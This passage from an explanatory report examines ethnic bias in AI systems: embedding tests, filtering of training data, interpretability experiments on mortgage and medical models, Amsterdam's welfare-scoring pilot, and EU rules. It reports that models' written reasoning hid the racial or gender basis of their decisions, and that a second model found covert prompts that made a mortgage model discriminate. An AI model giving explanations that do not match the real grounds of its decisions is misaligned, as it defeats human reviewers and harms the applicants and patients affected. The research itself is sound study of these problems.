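*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that a researcher can make a word look biased in either direction by picking suitable comparison words. If each set contains only one name, the test's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Caliskan and colleagues avoided picking the words themselves by taking their lists from earlier psychological studies. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm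 that a stereotype exists but can't prove that there is none.

Modern language models compute new numbers for a word each time it appears, so "black" can have different numbers in "black coffee" and "black voters". The embedding test is therefore good evidence of the associations in web text, but weaker evidence of what a chatbot will do with them.

### Who writes the text and who appears in it

Some groups write very little of the text that models learn from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American English, the dialect in the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues. A classifier found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in 11 of the collections, and in 0.0009% of documents in the other, which contained only educational pages.

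Much of this small amount was not everyday speech. In C4, a widely used collection, about 12% of the documents in the dialect overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Three native speakers read a sample from C4 and thought that 51% of the texts they recognised as the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict.

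Filtering makes the shortage of African American English text worse. C4's developers removed pages that contained any word on a blocklist. Deas and colleagues found that this removed about 37% of the documents in the dialect, compared with 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automated filters that developers use to select text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American English than texts in the English associated with white Americans.

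The people mentioned on web pages are also an unrepresentative group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked for people with Wikipedia pages in samples of English web text from August 2024. Western men accounted for 67% of mentions and Western women for 17%. Men they call "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans, accounted for 12%, and "post-colonial" women for the remaining 4%.

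The study then applied seven filters to the samples. The filters that target harmful language usually removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, while the effect of origin was small and depended on the filter. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 3.0% of mentions of post-colonial women, while a list of hate terms removed 0.5% and 0.9%, respectively. A filter that selected pages resembling Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

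This evidence is only correlational, because neither team trained models on different versions of the text to see whether their stereotypes changed. The amount of text in a language does not, by itself, seem to predict how many harmful stereotypes models produce in it. *StereoTales* (2026) counted these stereotypes across 23 models and found no significant correlation with each language's share of web pages. The models produced 171 distinct harmful associations in Italian, 157 in Arabic and 150 in English. However, the raters were based in Britain and may have missed stereotypes more familiar elsewhere.

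### Post-training as a mask or a cure

When developers post-train a model on human feedback, raters will prefer that it answer "no" if asked whether Somalis are dishonest, and the model will learn to give that answer.

This training could weaken the association between Somalis and dishonesty wherever it might affect an answer, or it could teach the model to recognise questions about ethnic groups and answer those carefully. Raters can't tell which has happened from the questions they see, because the difference appears only on questions they never thought to ask, such as those in the dialect tests.

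Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Aligned but Blind*. They tested Meta's open model Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had learned from the same raw text. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, for example that black is related to "revolver". Others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

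| Task | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairing "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training, the only difference between the versions, nearly eliminated agreement with open stereotypes but made the biased pairings much more common.

To find out why, the researchers used activation patching, which *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of post-training, describes as replacing a model's internal states with states from different conditions. They took the states that the smaller Llama 3 8B had computed for "black" and "white" during the pairing task and inserted them into a new question, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the inserted states shifted the answer toward colour, by almost exactly as much as states from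 prompts that were openly about colour. In the version without post-training, they shifted it slightly toward race.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model often fails to represent race when the context is ambiguous, so the caution it learned about race has no effect. They tested this by replacing the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The drop is causal evidence that how the model interprets the two words affects its answers, though most of the bias remained.

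Some of the model's answers may concern the colour black rather than Black people. English has many phrases, such as "black mark", that connect the colour with bad things. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable way to measure possible offence, but it may exaggerate how far post-training strengthened associations with Black people.

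The results for names support this objection. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colours, the post-trained model gave the stereotypical answer only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. This resembles the preference for Black-sounding names in many recent hiring experiments. Post-training seems to work quite well, or even to overcorrect, when the prompt makes race obvious. The case that post-training only masks prejudice is strongest for cues that developers did not think of, such as dialect.

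### Information that a model contains but may not use

A model that gives fair answers may still contain a stereotyped association, so some researchers look for it inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. If a simple classifier can predict a person's ethnicity from those numbers, the numbers contain information about ethnicity. As in the X-ray studies, this is only a correlation, because the model may not use that information.

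*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared where three small open models contained information about stereotypes with where that information affected their answers. The information was easiest to detect in the middle layers, but its estimated influence was greatest in the last layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. The study covered traits such as age and disability but not ethnicity. The pattern may vary, since *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that wording associated with men or women was both easy to detect and influential in a model's early layers.

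*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) included race in experiments that replaced a model's internal information about one demographic group with information about another, then measured whether the model's predictions moved toward the second group. For combinations of age and political party, replacing the output of all 32 parts of one layer moved predictions toward the second group in 59% of trials. The same intervention had no significant effect for combinations of race and religion. A model can evidently contain information about ethnicity that has little detectable influence on a particular task.

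### Changing ethnicity inside a mortgage test

Researchers can test whether an association inside a model influences its output by changing the model's internal numbers and keeping the prompt the same. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model that appeared to be fair. They gave it 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with white-associated names, a difference of two applications.

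The numbers inside the model still differed between the two groups. The researchers averaged this difference at each layer and added it to the numbers for individual applications, a technique called steering:

new state = old state + strength × (average for Black-associated names − average for White-associated names)

Researchers steered the model on 32 approved applications with White-associated names. When they steered some middle layers at the highest strength, the model then rejected nearly all of them. When they steered it in the opposite direction on rejected applications with Black-associated names, it rarely approved them.

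The experiment shows that the model's information about race can change its decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. The average difference between the groups was about 1% of the size of the model's internal state. At the highest strength, the researchers added 40 times that difference, changing the state by roughly 40% of its size, far more than a name does. As a check, they steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also smaller, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

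Their experiment with prompts is closer to what could happen at a bank. A second model searched for instructions that would make the first reject more applicants with Black-associated names without telling it to discriminate. The most effective instruction told the first model to consider names and regional markers when judging applicants' credibility, and produced approval rates of 37.6% for White-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated ones. Another mentioned only careers and residential background, but the rates still differed, at 15.6% and 7.8% respectively. A bank that asked a model for applicants who resembled its best past customers could accidentally get a similar result.

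The researchers also made the model discriminate by retraining just 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence of a hidden prejudice, because they trained it to reject applicants with Black-associated names. The result shows that the model can easily learn to use names in its decisions, but an unprejudiced model might learn this too.

### Medical notes and indirect cues

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder to study how two small Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, represent hospital discharge notes. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, each active in only a small share of texts. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but one feature in each model predicted moderately well whether the patient was Black. It was active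 on the words "African American", and also on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

The researchers then artificially increased the activity of this feature and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to explain their answers, and none of their explanations mentioned race, so a doctor could not have found the cause by reading them.

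When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model made the patient Black in 88% of cases. Switching the feature off reduced this to 46%. But in more realistic tasks based on patients' notes, switching off all the features related to race hardly changed the answers, even though stating a patient's race had a small effect. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in these tasks, information about race may be spread more widely and mixed with medical information. Similarly, the same kind of tool found no racial feature in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model.

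In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) also found that this information is scattered. They studied individual neurons, the small units that calculate a model's internal numbers, in three open models. One neuron in Llama favoured Chinese surnames and another favoured words about the Caribbean. In all three models, some neurons linked to Native Americans favoured words about colonialism.

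The models linked indirect cues in medical notes, such as a patient's language or country of origin, to countries more than to races. For white patients, these cues led to words such as "Moscow", and for Black patients often to "Haiti" or "Caribbean". A hospital's note about an interpreter is much like the language note in Hodan's file, and deleting a single feature for race might not remove its effect. When Hu and colleagues reversed the neurons they had identified, some biased predictions changed, but substantial bias remained.

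### Whether the findings apply to leading models

Most of these experiments on models' internals used open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders generally can't repeat them on the leading commercial models because the developers don't release those models' parameters.

The details probably don't carry over to other models, since they already differ between small ones. In the mortgage test, steering mostly affected applications with White-associated names in Gemma but those with Black-associated names in Qwen2.5 14B, and it produced no reliable changes in Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour also differed by size in the tests by Sun and colleagues, where the post-trained Llama 3 8B agreed with 61.1% of open stereotypes and the 70B version with 8.1%. Findings about why the smaller model pairs "black" with "guilty" may therefore not explain the larger one's behaviour.

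Such associations are more likely to exist across models, because developers train most models on similar web text. Ahsan and Wallace found comparable features in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. But they did not show that these features influence its answers, and a leading model may use them less, or in other situations.

### What a model infers about its user

The cases so far involved the ethnicity of an applicant or patient described in the prompt. A model can also infer the ethnicity of the person writing to it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that small open models do this from hints, but their evidence is correlational and does not show whether the inferred group changes the answer.

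Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that markers of identity in users' wording consistently influenced models' answers. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who had the same symptoms. They also recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. Their answers to factual questions were more likely to fit a conservative view for older users and a liberal view for younger ones.

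The pain treatment audit by Young and Matthews and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users' names had more reassuring results. Much of the disagreement may come from the cues tested. Those studies used names or stated identities, which post-training seems to handle well, whereas Kearney and colleagues looked at how users write. The dialect experiments showed a similar contrast.

Wording can convey more than ethnicity. If Hodan and Emily describe the same headache in different words, a model may also pick up differences in education, region or how worried each of them sounds. Different advice would still be unfair to whoever got the worse answer, but it would not prove that the model had inferred Hodan's ethnicity and acted on it. To show that, a researcher would have to change the inferred ethnicity inside the model while leaving Hodan's words unchanged.

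## Trials of ways to remove the bias

An attempt to remove bias also tests an explanation of it. If a benefits office deletes the postcode from its score and the gap between groups disappears, the postcode was probably the cause. If the gap remains, other features must carry similar information. The best-documented attempt was in Amsterdam, which worked from 2019 to 2023 on Smart Check, a welfare score intended to be fair.

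### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted software called Smart Check to make the caseworker's selection, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

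The program scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit of the model, identifies two weaknesses in this data. The label "investigation-worthy" depended on staff's subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

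In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

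The city then had to decide which gap to close. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

As in Sweden, the flags were more often correct for the minority, but innocent members of the minority were more likely to be flagged than other innocent people. The city chose to equalise the second row because it saw unnecessary investigations as a burden that all groups should share equally.

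That choice can still leave innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as needing an investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 37% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of the innocent Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the training data

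To correct the model, the developers changed how much each old file counted in training. An invented example shows how this works. An office has 1,000 old files, and staff judged 60% of the 400 non-Western applicants worth investigating, compared with 45% of the 600 Western ones. The overall rate is 51%, and the programmers choose weights that give both groups this rate:

| | Files | Weight of each file | Weighted total |
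|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.850 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.225 | 196 |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.133 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.891 | 294 |

The two groups look equally risky in the weighted data, so an input that only helps to tell them apart no longer helps the program predict the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same four directions.

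At first, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, which supports the explanation that the original model had learned its bias from the difference between the groups' labels. In internal tests, the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But other gaps widened. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, as one would expect from the conflict between fairness measures. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality made this worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could pass a test on nationality and still discriminate against, for example, migrant women in certain districts.

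### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The table shows whom each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Not Dutch | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct than theirs.

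The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data were suspicious, which led it to overestimate how common suspicious cases were among ordinary applicants. The city sent everyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot was small. If it included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. A difference at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in six. The weights may also have suited the old investigations better than the new applicants. In either case, the pilot suggests that a correction that works on past files can fail on new applicants.

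### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to improve the model. The case for continuing was stronger than the results suggest, because stopping returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed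 it several times.

The people the system would have scored had objected from the start. The city's Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the developers to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory and said the council had always said so. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

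A biased human process is a good reason to look for a better one, but the model was not an improvement, because it led to more investigations without better results. The city could also have corrected its caseworkers without software, since it had already measured their errors.

### Deleting ethnicity and testing for bias

Smart Check's first model had no input for nationality and still disadvantaged people with a non-Western one. The Dutch childcare benefits model likewise went on ranking foreigners as high risk after officials had deleted its nationality indicator. Deletion fails because several weak proxies can together identify a group quite well. Suppose that a minority makes up 20% of applicants, and that three features are each twice as common in the minority as among everyone else. If the features are otherwise unrelated, the odds that someone with all three belongs to the minority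 are:

(20 ÷ 80) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, so a program that finds higher error rates in the minority's old files can give extra weight to the three features when programmers remove the nationality column. Deleting those features as well may not be reasonable, since one could be the applicant's income, which the office needs.

Deleting the column may also prevent the office from noticing the problem. The city could find Smart Check's bias and try to reduce it by reweighting only because it knew applicants' nationalities. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits fund said it had never audited its score for bias.

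An office can allow an outside test without handing over personal data. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving the reporters individual records, so they sent their code to the city, which ran it and returned totals for each group. The method requires some trust. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, although the differences didn't change the conclusions.

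European agencies have often been unsure whether they may use ethnic data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, removes some of this doubt. Developers of "high-risk" systems could already use sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to the developers and users of other AI.

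An organisation may use ethnic data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the ethnic data once it has corrected the bias. It must also keep the data from other parties, so an auditor would probably have to send in code to run on the data, as the reporters did in Amsterdam. For organisations that use a system but did not build it, the rule only permits this use of ethnic data, so an agency that prefers not to know whom its score affects can ignore it.

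### Instructions against bias

A simpler remedy for bias in language models is to tell them not to discriminate, which worked in early experiments. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task.

Researchers gave models résumés with names typical of Black or White men or women and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt in the main tests included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages.

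These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In the open model Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of Meta produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

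Deleting Meta's language about diversity, a suspected cause, left the gaps about the same. Another possible cause is the anti-bias instruction, which may lead a model to compensate for expected discrimination. The main tests can't rule this out because they all included such an instruction.

When résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network, the models also favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Derek Mobley, whose résumé lists Morehouse, alleges the opposite effect in his case against Workday. The experiment is weak evidence against his claim because it didn't test Workday's software.

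These models are now old. In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in five newer ones, but they used different applications and instructions, so their study isn't a replication. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment points to a similar weakness, since changing the instructions made a seemingly fair model discriminate. An employer can't assume that a prompt that passed one test will stay fair after someone rewrites the job description.

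### Editing a model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried to make the model's internal numbers neutral about race and gender. They began like the researchers who steered the mortgage model, by averaging the numbers for texts about Black and White people at each layer and taking the difference. This difference defines a direction, and each new text has a position along it. But instead of pushing the model further in one direction, they moved every text to the midpoint between the two groups:

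new state = old state − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts with Black-associated names have an average position of 2 and those with White-associated names an average of 6, so the midpoint is 4. If one application is at 2.5 and an otherwise identical one is at 5.5, the edit moves both to 4 and leaves their other numbers unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every word or part of a word.

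In four open models, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using artificial texts mostly unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models had responded to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

Moving every text to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, about 1.1 points for the larger of two Gemma 3 models, and 3.7 points for the smaller one. A simpler edit, which moved every text to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Where the models had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points.

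Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed racial information from two smaller models. This roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Hu and colleagues, and Ahsan and Wallace, had limited success editing models that read medical notes. One direction may be enough to separate Black from White Americans on a résumé, but not to capture everything a patient's notes convey about origin.

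Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on only two racial groups, so a Dutch employer would have to find and test new directions for Turkish or Moroccan applicants. The employer would also need access to the model's internal numbers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide that access for their leading models, so they would have to make the edit themselves.

### Human review

Agencies often defend a score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check, described publicly in the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, was for one employee to check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second to investigate and a third to decide. Staff also received training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The entry doesn't record how often they overruled the model. The city last changed the entry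 in September 2025, long after the pilot had failed, but it still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages.

Other evidence suggests that people seldom correct a score before it takes effect. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the American health programme, and people screening résumés in a study by Wilson and colleagues followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. Swedish investigators found no error for about 36% of the parents whom the parental benefit score had selected, but only after investigating them.

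For Hodan, the timing of the review therefore matters as much as its quality. A caseworker could spare her the whole episode by reading her file before stopping the payment, but a later review can only restore the money.

Even an early and careful review may leave the disparity unchanged. Suppose that a score wrongly flags 100 minority claimants and 50 others, and that a reviewer catches half the mistakes in each group. The office then investigates 50 innocent minority claimants and 25 others, still a ratio of two to one. To narrow the disparity, the reviewer would have to be more sceptical of flags on minority claimants, and so would need to know that the score tends to be wrong about them. At the Dutch student grants agency, officials picked minority students even more often than they would have by following the score alone.

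Reading a model's stated reasons may not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either one. A recruiter would have seen a plausible explanation about skills or experience and had no grounds to object.

### The dispute over a ban

On 11 June 2026, Amnesty International concluded that states should stop trying to repair risk profiling systems. Its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, even where humans make the final decision. The ban would also cover simple systems of fixed rules, such as the Dutch student grant score. Until states pass a ban, Amnesty International wants authorities to stop using, developing and selling the systems.

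Amnesty International mainly argues that the flaws are not technical. Developers have to use substitutes, such as rearrest for reoffending or honest mistakes for fraud, and these reflect whom the authorities have watched in the past. Amnesty also rejects using random samples as "ground truth" for building profiles. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* quotes Amnesty's further objection that human behaviour is "adaptive", which would limit prediction even with perfect records.

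A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism reached a similar but more conditional position in May 2026. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired its work on profiling, said in an interview with the University of Amsterdam that the government should halt its current profiling and use random samples or, where possible, check everyone. If it later considers profiling necessary, it should first have to show that the system works and does not discriminate. Algorithm Audit, which analysed the student grant checks, would also allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and only if the system uses no protected characteristics.

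Ghebreab says that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling. Amsterdam's pilot gives some support to such doubts, but the Swedish figures don't, since the parental benefit score found errors almost twice as often as random checks did. The difference also affects innocent people. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of Swedish applicants have a foreign background, and that the score's precision is 70% for them and 58% for others. With the reported ratios between the groups, 1,000 checks would turn out roughly like this:

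| | Errors found | Innocent people checked, foreign background | Innocent people checked, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the score | 635 | 136 | 229 |
| Chosen at random | 340 | 131 | 529 |

Random checks would fall on about as many innocent parents with a foreign background as checks based on the score do, and on more than twice as many other innocent parents. Most of the disparity arises because using the score means fewer checks on that second group. The calculation is rough, but it is the best argument for regulating profiling instead of banning it, because a ban could leave minorities hardly better off and subject more people to needless checks.

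Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the Swedish score predicted mistakes rather than fraud, and that an agency can prevent many mistakes with clearer rules or data from employers, as the Swedish agency now hopes to do. Investigating groups at equal rates also has value in itself, because a group whose members are investigated more often may reasonably conclude that the state distrusts it. A majority that rarely faces checks also has little reason to demand less harsh ones. Few agencies have published figures as favourable as Sweden's, so the commission's demand that the government first prove that a system works would probably stop many systems without a permanent ban.

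### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has banned a narrow set of practices and plans to regulate the rest. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains two relevant bans (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

One ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" limits the ban considerably, and software may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because the ban concerns individuals, it doesn't obviously cover software such as PredPol that predicts crime by area. It probably doesn't cover Hodan's score either, because the score predicts errors on a form, which are not necessarily crimes.

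The other ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer an individual's race, religion or certain other traits. A shop in the EU could not lawfully use cameras to sort its customers by race. But the ban makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, which AlgorithmWatch reads as an exemption for the police. A European police force that bought something like Dahua's "Uyghur warnings" might not breach this ban, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers ethnicity from a surname or a résumé, since neither is biometric. Germany's dialect software is harder to classify, because it analyses a person's voice but infers a region rather than a trait such as race.

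Most of the systems in this field fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which allows them under conditions such as data quality checks, documentation and human oversight. The category includes software that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. One example in the European Commission's guidelines, which a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*, describes as a draft, is a system that flags benefit applications for investigation. The Commission considers it high-risk even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag alone can delay or suspend a payment. Under the Act's rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a developer can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but never if the system profiles people. Simple rules that officials write by hand, such as those for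 the Dutch student grant, may not count as AI under the Act.

The July 2026 amendment left both bans unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. These rules will now apply to benefit scores and hiring tools from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time. The amendment also sets out how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation through the national supervisor, which may help claimants who can't get it themselves.

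Older systems have more time to comply. If Hodan's benefits office was already using its score before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030.
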